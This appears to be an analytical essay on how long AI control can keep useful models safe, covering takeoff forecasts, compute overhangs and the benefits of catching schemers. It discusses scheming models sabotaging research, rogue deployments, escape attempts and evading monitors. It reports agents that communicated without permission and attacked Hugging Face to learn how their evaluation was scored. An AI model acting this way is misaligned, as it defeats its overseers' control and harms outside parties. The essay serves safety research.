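Nobody knows how much research the plan requires. Redwood's 30 years is an assumption made for its example. At a 30x speedup, an extra year of research adds only about 12 days, but the amount of research needed is uncertain by decades. The plan needs seven months if the research would take 10 years unaided, and about three years and seven months if it would take 100 years. One later estimate puts the work at 100 to 500 times the leading company's lead time.

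The company might be able to aim lower than Redwood does. Carlsmith suggests aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks this is probably much easier than learning to align a superintelligence, and the resulting AIs could help with the rest. On this approach, *R* is only the research needed to reach that first goal. The remaining work would still need to be done, and Carlsmith warns that developers could build such an AI and not have enough time to use it.

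The speed-up is just as uncertain, and 30x would be hard to reach. For the company as a whole to do research 30 times faster, no more than about 3 per cent of the original work could remain at human speed, even if models did everything else instantly. If people had to do 5 per cent of Redwood's 30 years of work themselves, that part alone would take 18 months.

Models will also be better at some kinds of research than others. Carlsmith expects AI to be easier to use for alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof than for conceptual research, where they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Suppose half of the 30 years is experimental work, which AI makes 30 times faster, and the other half is conceptual work, which it makes only five times faster. If one half has to follow the other, the experimental work takes six months and the conceptual work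 takes three years, so speeding up the experimental work further could save at most six months.

Control lowers the usable speed-up because checking the model's work takes time. If oversight cut the speed-up from 30x to 10x, Redwood's plan would take three years and three months. A schemer could also hold back good ideas, which is harder to notice than an error in an idea it offers. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* distinguishes the work that is safe to give to AIs from the smaller amount that developers can be confident is safe. The formula should use the smaller amount. The paper describes a number in its analysis as "more-or-less made up" and asks for better estimates of how much useful work AIs could safely do.

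### Will safety research keep up?

The equal-acceleration example may be too favorable to safety research. In an essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better models help developers build even better ones. In the safety loop, people use models they can safely work with to get better at making AI safe, measuring its risks and holding back its development when necessary. Those improvements let them safely use more capable models, which can help them further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it.

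He has several worries about whether this will happen. The abilities needed for safety work may arrive much later than those needed to automate capabilities research. Even if they don't, they may arrive too late for anyone to do enough with them. Companies and governments may also put too little money, computing power and staff time into the work.

If AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold but safety research only fivefold, the two-year window in the earlier example still lasts 2.4 months but yields at most one year's worth of safety research. It would be worse if the safety speedup also came later. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario where AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but gives alignment research a large boost only in 2032. By then, developers would have made about 20 years' worth of capabilities progress at the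 old rate. Models might already be uncontrollable by the time they became very useful for safety research.

In the same forecast, most areas of capabilities research reach a 10x speed-up before safety research does. Its author gave five safety fields and five capabilities fields each a score out of ten for how easily AI could speed them up. The scores were based on seven factors and combined the author's own judgements with ratings from three chatbots. Capabilities fields averaged 6.45 and safety fields 5.21, with alignment theory lowest of all at 4.04. The main exception among the capabilities fields was better methods for initial training, which scored 5.37, below both AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

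The author gives the most weight to two factors, which almost cancel in the scores. Clear feedback favours capabilities research, because a researcher can quickly see whether a model's score went up, while scarce computing power favours safety research, which depends on it less. Most of the remaining gap comes from judgements that capabilities research needs less creative insight, that companies have more reason to automate it, and that schemers are less likely to sabotage it. Those judgements are plausible, but the author spent only about a week on the forecast and is unsure of both the scores and the weights. The forecast gives some reason to expect capabilities research to accelerate first, but it doesn't indicate how large the lead would be.

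In a reply to a reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agrees it is "very possible" that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than safety research. One of his critics goes further and doubts that safety research has a comparable feedback loop at all. On this view, every advance in capabilities leaves safety further behind, and only a halt or a pause is likely to give safety an edge.

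The critic is right that the loops differ. A better model is more or less automatically a better capabilities researcher, but it can help with safety only after somebody finds a safe way to use it and chooses to spend its time on safety. However, the plan requires only a certain amount of safety research while models are still useful and controllable. Safety research doesn't have to outpace capabilities research indefinitely. A slower loop could still produce enough if the amount needed is modest or developers hold capabilities back.

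Carlsmith acknowledges that holding back also stalls the safety loop, because more capable models stop arriving. How much that matters depends on how much research is left. A company with a 30x model and 30 years of research ahead of it loses at most a year by staying where it is, but it loses almost ten if the research would take 300 years.

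## How could a fast takeoff or an overhang shorten the window?

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI may soon do most of the research that improves AI, and some of that research doesn't require more chips.

### The software feedback loop

Developers make AI more capable by using more computing power and by improving its software (training methods, data and the tools wrapped around a finished model). Adding computing power is slow because it requires building chips and data centres, but a company can improve its software using the chips it already owns. If AI systems do the software research, each improvement gives the company more or better AI researchers to look for the next one.

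But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort counts all the work done so far, so 200 people contribute twice as much in a year as 100 people. Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves in some other way that helps research just as much.

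Suppose AI does all the research and the company has a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the research workforce. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in the same time. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work, so the larger workforce finishes it in about 70 per cent of the time. If *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

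Real researchers also get in one another's way and have to share chips for their experiments, so doubling the workforce doesn't double the pace. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this with a second number, *p*. If a doubling of software takes *D* months, the next one takes

*D* × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

months. In the simple example *p* is 1, but their median estimate is 0.3. A low *p* doesn't change whether progress accelerates, but it makes any acceleration much gentler. With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 1.2, their median for *r*, each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before.

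### How quickly could developers cross the window?

In work at Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. Davidson and Houlden extended that work in a later Forethought paper, where they tried to estimate how fast and how far the explosion would go.

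Davidson and Houlden start from the day a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software progress to speed up only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because experiments still need chips. Survey estimates from five AI researchers imply a speedup of about 10 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure because weaker models will probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

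They then ran many simulations and found a roughly 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into one year, and a 40 per cent chance that it would fit into four months. Three years is about how long it took to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. For ten years of progress, the chances were about 20 per cent for one year and 10 per cent for four months.

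Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a loop that quickly dies down to one that accelerates hard. They began with a measured value of about 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because the company's stock of chips would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because ideas should be harder to find by 2030. Without the doubling, *r* falls below 1 even before the last subtraction. So whether progress accelerates at all depends on that doubling, which they based on small experiments and studies of human productivity.

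The window could be short even if they are wrong about *r*, because most of the speed in their median case comes from the initial boost. Putting their median values into the formula gives two years of progress in about five and a half months. After the boost, the pace never rises by more than about 16 per cent, because *r* declines as software approaches its limits. If *r* started at exactly 1, so that progress never accelerated after the boost, the same progress would take about seven and a half months. Under this model, the window would be long only if *r* were well below 1 or the initial boost were small.

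Two of the forecast's assumptions bias it in opposite directions. It holds computing power constant after deployment, though computing power would probably keep growing and speed up progress further. It also assumes that nobody stops to understand what the AI has built or to check that it is safe. A company that practises control would stop often, so it would move more slowly than the forecast, but a rival that didn't bother with safeguards might not.

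It is also unclear when Redwood's window would open on this path. Redwood had in mind models that speed up research about 30 times, which is near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial boost. Safety research may need fewer chips than capabilities research, so it may speed up more. If it doesn't speed up more, models might become transformatively useful only after the fast period has begun.

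The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the timeline that speakers used at the 2026 control conference, expects a somewhat slower takeoff. According to the economist Li Gan, the group estimates that developers going at full speed would take 18 months to get from an automated coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI 2027*, a scenario that some of the same forecasters published in 2025, allowed about 13 months from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of anything faster than that at roughly 20 per cent.

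An eighteen-month takeoff might not leave enough time for Redwood's plan of a year and three months, because the useful period might cover only part of the takeoff and progress would be uneven. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff of this length in which computing power doubles every six months and research becomes ten times as fast for the same computing power. If research speed also doubles whenever computing power quadruples, developers take about 15 months to cover the first half of his capability scale and three months to cover the second half. Two windows covering the same range of capability could therefore differ fivefold in duration, depending on where they fall on the scale. The exact ratio means little because Gan's scale is arbitrary, but in any accelerating takeoff, a window covering a given range of capability is shorter if it opens later.

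Other forecasters have been more doubtful about acceleration. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 per cent.

### Has the acceleration started?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In the same month, its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. These findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about 35 per cent faster. But the pace could rise sharply later. By the same arithmetic, automating half the work would double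 the pace, and automating 90 per cent would make it ten times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of the feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on the product of three quantities: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, how much model capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research effort increases when models become more capable. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement produces a proportionally larger one.

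They estimate that algorithms have been improving about threefold a year while research effort has grown at about the same rate, so the first quantity is about 1. The second is about 6.5 when capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

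To see how close Anthropic might be, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Nobody had clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold of 15 per cent a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

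This is good evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over that period, because the economists think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It is weaker evidence about the present, because the last few points could have brought a much larger gain than the average over all 16, and the economists think the gain per point is rising. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing power that went to running coding models grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. A company wouldn't usually commit that much scarce computing power unless it thought the models were becoming much more useful.

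Even if the threshold is still some way off, a developer could go from useful models to uncontrollable ones before reaching it. Progress can be very fast without being self-sustaining, as long as companies keep adding chips and researchers. Knowing whether the pace would keep rising on its own is therefore not enough to work out how many months the window would last.

Today's models may not be doing the hardest parts of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many observers think such agents still take only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a long-running contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and by METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours.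 METR gave six AI models an already heavily optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions.

### Where might the loop stall?

Cunningham and colleagues describe several bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration. Models might lack the judgement to choose good research projects, leaving that choice to people. Experiments might need more chips than a company has. Developers could run short of good data. Human review of code had already become a constraint at Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

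A code review bottleneck protects the window only while the company keeps requiring review. If the company lets Claude's successors approve their own code to go faster, it passes through the window sooner and with weaker safeguards. A chip shortage is more dependable protection because managers can't waive it.

Some bottlenecks would produce a burst of progress followed by a stall. If two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total computing power needed. After that, progress depends on the process it can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt and think AI's uneven research skills are likely to cause some.

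A spurt could help or hurt control, depending on where it ends. If it ends inside the window, developers have useful models and a natural pause in which to use them. If it ends beyond the window, the pause comes too late to help. Nobody knows how to predict where a spurt will end, so it would be unwise to plan on it ending inside the window.

Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration is more likely at first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as coding, much of mathematics and improving algorithms. Hacking is also easy to check, but a lot of safety research isn't, so models could improve faster at hacking than at safety research. That would shrink the range of capabilities in which models are useful but still controllable, and the acceleration would also move them through that range sooner.

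Two of the paper's contributors say in an informal METR note (2026) that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems fair. The 2026 evidence suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun, but it doesn't give good reason to expect a long warning before one begins.

### Do physical experiments set a speed limit?

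A different argument for a slower takeoff is that some physical processes take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. A brilliant biologist, for example, still has to wait for cells to grow. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a superintelligent AI would still need time-consuming experiments to develop new physical technology, and that this limits how quickly it could gain decisive power.

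Luuk illustrates the point with a simulation in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis and tests it. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the best one available, but every agent takes equally long to run a test. If one agent picks the best hypothesis 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and both otherwise choose at random, the better one can never be more than nine times as fast. In a digital setting, an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs about nine units of time. If each test takes 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even that agent needs about 900.

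Luuk assumes that a clever AI wouldn't find ways to shorten experiments or do without them, so his simulation can't be used to test whether it would. His argument is plausible for new medicines or materials, but it matters much less for the control window, because a model doesn't need a laboratory to defeat safeguards. Luuk himself treats purely digital work as the main exception.

He also uses "fast" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of weeks. Even if he is right that a takeoff can't happen that quickly, it could still happen in three months, which would be disastrously short for Redwood's plan. Physical limits would help more after a model had escaped, since it might need months or years to build anything that gave it power over people. Physical limits also slow how quickly companies can get new chips, but the software loop could run on the chips they already have, which is one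 reason to take it seriously.

### Three kinds of overhang

Even if research never accelerates, capability could jump when a developer starts using something it already has, such as spare computing power, unused methods or hidden ability. Each of these affects the window differently.

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. In one of Davidson and Houlden's examples, a company with enough chips to train an AI that automates research could run the equivalent of about a million human researchers.

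A large surplus of computing power moves the lower edge of the window down, because many copies of a fairly good model may be transformatively useful when a few wouldn't be. This helps developers, who can start on safety research with weaker models. But the surplus may also move the upper edge down. A million copies produce far more work than people can read, and even a small failure rate in monitoring would let many harmful actions through. Developers can use some of the chips to run more monitors, so the upper edge needn't fall as far as the lower one. Whether the window widens or narrows depends largely on how developers divide their chips between doing the work and checking it.

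The company could also put spare chips into training a larger model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power went into final training runs, and nearly all the rest into experiments. In principle, a company that temporarily stopped its experiments could make a training run about ten times as large without buying any chips. The next model could then be capable enough to cross much of the window in one step, even though the capability levels at which models become useful and stop being controllable would stay the same.

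Unused algorithms can cause the same kind of leap, because some are of little use until developers have enough computing power for them. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability depends on computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but computing power limits how advanced a model's algorithms can be. While developers still have better algorithms they haven't been able to use, doubling computing power quadruples capability. Once they have used them all, the same doubling only doubles capability. A developer who extrapolated from the slower period would badly underestimate progress during the faster one.

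A new method can also lower the upper edge of the window. Recurrent depth might do this by letting models reason more without writing it down. A method that makes reasoning easier to read would raise the upper edge, so using a method that had been sitting unused wouldn't always shorten the window.

The third kind of overhang is ability that a finished model already has but can't fully show until somebody gives it better tools. For example, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on a set of interactive puzzles that are new to the player. The same model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

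Someone who had seen only the lower score would have considerably underestimated Astra, although puzzles aren't hacking or sabotage and OpenAI already knew how to get the higher score. The same mistake could be dangerous in a control evaluation. A red team with poor tools might conclude that a model couldn't defeat the safeguards, and the model could become uncontrollable months later when a colleague released better tools. Developers can guard against this by allowing a margin for future tools. The margin lowers the window's practical upper limit, because developers have to stop relying on a model before it reaches the level where control would fail.

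Better tools could also help the monitors. A weaker, trusted model might catch more bad behaviour if it could process more of a long task at once. If monitors gained as much from new tools as the models they watched, the upper edge of the window would move little or might even rise. Hidden ability is most dangerous when a scheming model benefits from it before the monitors do.

### Does a pause build an overhang?

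People who oppose pausing AI development often argue that a pause would make the eventual takeoff faster. They say chip factories would keep producing during the pause, so developers would have a large stock of new chips to use at once when it ended.

We can roughly estimate an overhang's effect with Gan's model, in which computing power doubles every six months and so quadruples during a year's pause. If a company then gives its usual half of computing power to capabilities research, and research speed again doubles when computing power quadruples, it completes the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. The overhang therefore cancels nearly seven months of the year's delay, and the company finishes only about five months later than if it had never paused.

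Whether this harms control depends on when the pause comes. If it comes before models are transformatively useful, the company gains a year with models that can't help much, then has less time with models that can. If it comes when models are already useful and still controllable, the company can use them during the 12-month pause and the 11-month takeoff that follows, for a total of 23 months, compared with 18 months without a pause. Counting the whole takeoff as the window is generous, but the pause's timing would matter for a narrower window too.

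The company also doesn't have to use all its new chips to go faster. Gan points out that after a year's pause it could follow the original 18-month path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could put the rest into safety research. This works only if something holds the company to the slower path after the pause, which may be hard when a rival also has a large stock of chips.

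The assumption that computing power keeps doubling is also open to doubt. Better models bring in more money, which companies use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop and note that most of the money companies spend still comes from investors who expect future progress. A long pause would probably make investors less eager, so the stock of chips might grow much more slowly than Gan assumes. A short pause wouldn't discourage investors in this way, but it wouldn't build much of an overhang either. At Gan's rate of growth, OpenAI's computing power would have grown by only about 5 per cent during its two-week pause in some of its training in the summer of 2026.

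After a pause, chips may also be less useful than they look. Developers learn how to train large models partly by training them, and algorithms have tended to improve most at the largest scales, so a company that had run no large experiments for a year would have some catching up to do. But if the pause stopped only the largest training runs, researchers could keep developing new methods on small models and apply them all to large ones when it ended. A pause that also covered research on methods would therefore build a smaller overhang, but governments would find it harder to enforce.

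The argument is right that a pause can be partly self-defeating, but it doesn't show that a pause leaves developers with less time overall. In the example from Gan's model, even a company that rushes after a pause finishes later than one that never paused.

### When progress comes in jumps

Capabilities increase in steps as developers train one model after another. Developers can use the window only if at least one of these models falls inside it.

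Suppose the window is 25 points wide, as on Harris's made-up scale. If each new model gains 10 points, two or three models will fall inside it. If each gains 40 points, a developer might go from a model just below the window to one well above it. The chance that a model lands inside is the width of the window divided by the size of the jump, provided the starting point is random and the jump is larger than the window. Here that is 25/40, or 62.5 per cent, which leaves a 37.5 per cent chance that developers never have a model that is both transformatively useful and controllable.

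| Gain per model | Average number of models in the window | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 100% |
| 10 points | 2.5 | 100% |
| 25 points | 1 | 100% |
| 40 points | 0.6 | 62.5% |
| 100 points | 0.25 | 25% |

Large jumps are worse than small ones even when the average pace is the same. Suppose one company gains 10 points every three months and another gains 40 points once a year. Each spends seven and a half months in the window on average. The first company is sure to get six or nine months, while the second has a 37.5 per cent chance of never having a useful, controllable model and otherwise gets a full year. The larger jumps might still look attractive if the safety research could be done in a year but not in nine months.

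If the window includes several models, a developer can also try its safeguards on one model, find out what went wrong, and fix them before the next model arrives. With only one model, it has to get the safeguards right the first time.

If a developer notices that its next model would skip the window, it can try to make a weaker one that is useful but still controllable. It could train a smaller model with the new method, or use a version saved partway through training. This would often work, because a method that produces a very capable model can usually produce a weaker one. But if the jump in capability comes from tools that somebody adds later, or if the model hides its abilities during testing, the developer might not realise it had skipped the window until it was already using an uncontrollable model. A company in a close race might also be reluctant to use its chips on a deliberately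 weaker model.

Google DeepMind's plan for safe AI depends on jumps of this size not happening. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general capabilities won't jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. They think developers would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from the chatbots of the time to a system that could replace all human economic activity. Smaller steps let developers test their methods as they go and prepare for the next few levels of capability instead of for every possible AI.

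Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop and leave "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems. Their assumption about progress relates capability to inputs, not calendar time, so it supports the existence of models inside the window but doesn't establish how many months those models would stay at the frontier. A developer could go through five models inside the window in only ten weeks.

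An overhang could break the condition that inputs rise gradually. If a company suddenly puts ten times as much computing power into a training run, its next model may be far more capable even though capability still follows inputs smoothly. DeepMind's assumption could then be correct without preventing the company from skipping the window. To benefit from the assumption, a company has to raise its inputs in small steps, including when it draws on computing power and methods it has held in reserve.

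Shah and colleagues want "anytime" safeguards, which a developer could put in place quickly when needed, because powerful AI might arrive soon. Such safeguards would also help in a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's median values imply a window of five and a half months. Three months of set-up would take more than half of that time, while two weeks would take less than a tenth.

Shah and colleagues focus on safeguards that fit the way developers already train and run models, so that developers can install them quickly. This is sensible if the first dangerous models resemble today's. If a new training method causes the jump in capabilities, some of those safeguards may no longer fit, and the developer would have to rebuild them when it had the least time.

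## Which benefits of control survive a short window?

If the window lasts about six months, a 15-month research plan won't fit inside it. But control has benefits besides getting safety research out of a model, and they need very different amounts of time. Safeguards can stop a hostile model from causing a catastrophe or corrupting the research that shapes its successors. They can also expose a scheming model, which gives people evidence to act on, and they may let developers bargain with it.

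| Benefit of control | Time it needs | What could spoil it in a six-month window |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping an early catastrophe | None beyond having safeguards ready | The safeguards are late or switched off |
| Stopping sabotage of research on later models | Weeks, or as long as it takes to train the next model | The sabotage is too gradual for anyone to notice in time |
| Catching a schemer and producing evidence | One bad action, then days to months for people to respond | The schemer waits, or nobody acts on the evidence |
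| Bargaining with a misaligned model | Weeks to months | The model doesn't believe the offer |
| Extracting a large amount of safety research | A year or more | Too few months remain after set-up |

Apart from the last row, which follows Redwood's example, these times are rough judgements.

### Benefits that start on the first day

A safeguard that blocks a harmful action is useful as soon as a model attempts one, and a lot can go wrong even in a week. In *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, an interview recorded in February 2025, Shlegeris imagines an AI company running perhaps 100,000 copies of a model, each working about 15 times as fast as a human. Together, they would do about 29,000 years' worth of human work in a week.

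Shlegeris worries more about these copies misusing the company's own computers than about a model escaping to the internet. An escaped model would have no money and few chips, so it might manage to run only ten copies of itself. A model that stayed inside could have 100,000 copies thinking about how to cause trouble. It might also influence the training of future models, or plant hidden weaknesses in weapons it was helping to build.

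In a rogue deployment, a model gets copies of itself running without the company's monitoring. In a comment on *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, a March 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, Greenblatt wrote that the company's alignment research couldn't rescue the situation if a rogue deployment had wide permissions and a large share of the company's computing power. He thinks control averts catastrophe in some possible futures by stopping problems like this, and he would be "substantially less excited" about it if evidence of risk were all it produced.

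Suppose alignment is difficult but solvable, and researchers are a few months from solving it. A schemer that corrupted their experiments could prevent them from ever finishing. Safeguards that held for those few months would let them finish, even if the schemer contributed no good ideas. A short window probably makes this situation less likely, because researchers have less time. But if they can finish within the window, control only needs to prevent sabotage until then.

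Sabotage is harder to stop than a rogue deployment because it needn't involve a single dramatic act. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* separates single actions that are clearly attacks from patterns that become suspicious only over many actions. A model might slant research results a little at a time, or repeatedly choose software designs that are more likely to have security holes. Someone has to collect many examples before such a pattern is convincing.

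A company that trained a new model every two weeks might not have time to gain these benefits. Greenblatt points out that companies can reverse some kinds of sabotage, and he is interested in safeguards that detect it afterward. That helps only if the company finds the damage before it uses the corrupted research to train a successor. With a shorter window, a company has to rely more on checking work before using it.

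### Models too weak to take over

As one of Harris's readers argued, control may also be useful before the window opens, because it could prevent sabotage and rogue deployments by models too weak to take over. If developers have such models for a year before a two-month window, safeguards could prevent lasting damage over a total of 14 months.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's response to it make this argument more persuasive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents under test had been communicating without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it had locked away the weights of the main model responsible, delayed some training, and begun requiring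 monitors to read its stronger models' reasoning whenever those models use tools in training or evaluations.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment within six months. She thinks such a deployment could grow into a takeover even if the agents that started it were fairly weak. They could recruit later, more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work. If she is right, the best time to stop a rogue deployment is at the start, while the agents are still weak enough for safeguards to contain them.

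The incident is weaker evidence about schemers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. They were trying to cheat, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a long-term plan to gain power. Cotra says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, so safeguards that would have stopped them might not stop a model that was trying hard.

OpenAI thinks its safeguards would have stopped them. It hadn't been running its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, but it says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own monitors in hindsight, so the exact lead time is uncertain. Even so, the immediate problem was that the monitors were off, and a longer window wouldn't have fixed that.

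### Why catching a model counts as success

Redwood Research counts catching a scheming model in time as a success because the AI company is then far more likely to shut the model down. Redwood's *Catching AIs red-handed* defines a catch as seeing the model do something that is strong direct evidence of scheming, such as deliberately trying to break into the data centre, rather than just making a strange remark or failing a task.

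People who worry about AI often say that developers have to get safety right on the first critical try, because a failure could be permanent. Redwood's researchers point out that a scheming model has the same problem, because one failed attempt could expose it, so it has to be fairly sure of success before it acts.

This reasoning depends on people responding when they catch the model. Suppose, as Redwood does at one point, that safeguards catch 99 per cent of escape attempts and the remaining 1 per cent succeed. A company that stops using the model after the first catch faces a 1 per cent risk of an escape. A company that keeps using it and learns nothing faces a risk of about 50 per cent after 69 attempts and 63 per cent after 100. If each catch instead taught the company enough to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the total risk would never exceed about 2 per cent, however many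 attempts the model made.

Redwood Research wants companies to commit in advance to stop using a model that has just tried to escape, because they may have to act quickly and many people will have reasons to object. For example, customers' contracts might penalise the company for making the model unavailable. The company could write an exception into those contracts before any escape attempt.

Redwood's researchers have since become less confident that companies would stop. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* describes what they consider the bare minimum response. A company that found a model it was using to be scheming would tell the public and halt nearly all use of every model at least as capable. It would restart only if independent experts with no conflict of interest judged that using the model was the company's best way to reduce risk. Before restarting, it would publish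 the decision, the reasons and the experts' names. The researchers predict that companies that keep using known schemers won't behave this responsibly.

Catching an escape attempt would still have some value if a company kept the model running. Shlegeris says the company's staff might reasonably feel safer the day after the catch than the day before. They already suspected that the model was scheming, and now they have seen an attempt fail and can use it to improve their monitoring. Redwood Research guesses that continuing with much the same safeguards would add one to five times the risk the company had already run before the catch. After somewhere between 10 and 1,000 catches, the company would probably have enough examples to remove most of the risk from further escape attempts.

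A short window makes this learning less likely. The schemer may attack very rarely, especially if it thinks that being caught once would make scheming much easier to remove. A company might then catch it only once, or never, during the whole window.

### Could anyone react within six months?

Suppose a catch is equally likely on any day of a six-month window. If people need two weeks to respond effectively, they will respond before the window closes in about 92 per cent of cases. If they need three months, the figure falls to half, and if they need six months, they will always be too late. A halt could keep the leading company inside the window for longer, but the company may not get as far as halting.

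OpenAI's response to its agents' behaviour in 2026 was slow at first and then fast. In late May, a team inside the company saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet access. In early July, the security team fixed a system after an outage that the agents had caused, and let the evaluations resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand how significant the communication was. A security alert on July 19 prompted a full investigation. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

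Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert, which would be almost a third of a six-month window. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI had the evidence but hadn't shown it to people who understood it and could stop the work.

OpenAI has since introduced a rule for the most severe alerts. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity that triggered it. This is close to the advance commitment Redwood wanted, and it would take almost no calendar time. But it is narrower than Redwood's minimum policy because it would pause only one activity, not every model of similar ability.

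Outside investigators also worked quickly. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, starting July 29, and published their findings four weeks later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like first investigations to be narrower so that the public gets basic facts sooner. Saving even two or three weeks could matter in a six-month window.

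This shows how fast one company can move after an embarrassing public failure. A government would also have to persuade people who don't work on AI safety and may always have doubted the danger. Shlegeris expected to put the chance of misalignment at about 30 per cent before a catch, so becoming certain would only roughly triple his estimate. Somebody who had put it at one in a thousand should raise their estimate far more. But he expects most committed sceptics to stay sceptical, perhaps by treating the catch as a strange exception.

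So a prepared company could probably respond well within six months. A government that had to write new rules after a company caught a schemer might not, especially if the catch came late or officials disagreed about what it meant. It would have a better chance if it had already decided what the company must do in that case.

### Does control hide the failures that would alarm people?

Kulveit argues that catching models quietly could make things worse. He thinks control makes little difference if alignment is going well, but if it is going badly, control stops the medium-sized accidents that would frighten people into acting, while leaving the largest disasters possible. He also thinks society already has many ways to resist a takeover, so in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, the wider world would have stopped it anyway and would also have had a warning.

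In a reply to readers, Kulveit compares control to a dam that can hold back a ten-year flood but not a fifty-year one. People feel safe and build houses beside the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also expects companies to play down whatever they catch by announcing something like "our safety systems performed as designed, preventing bad things", and he expects nobody to be alarmed.

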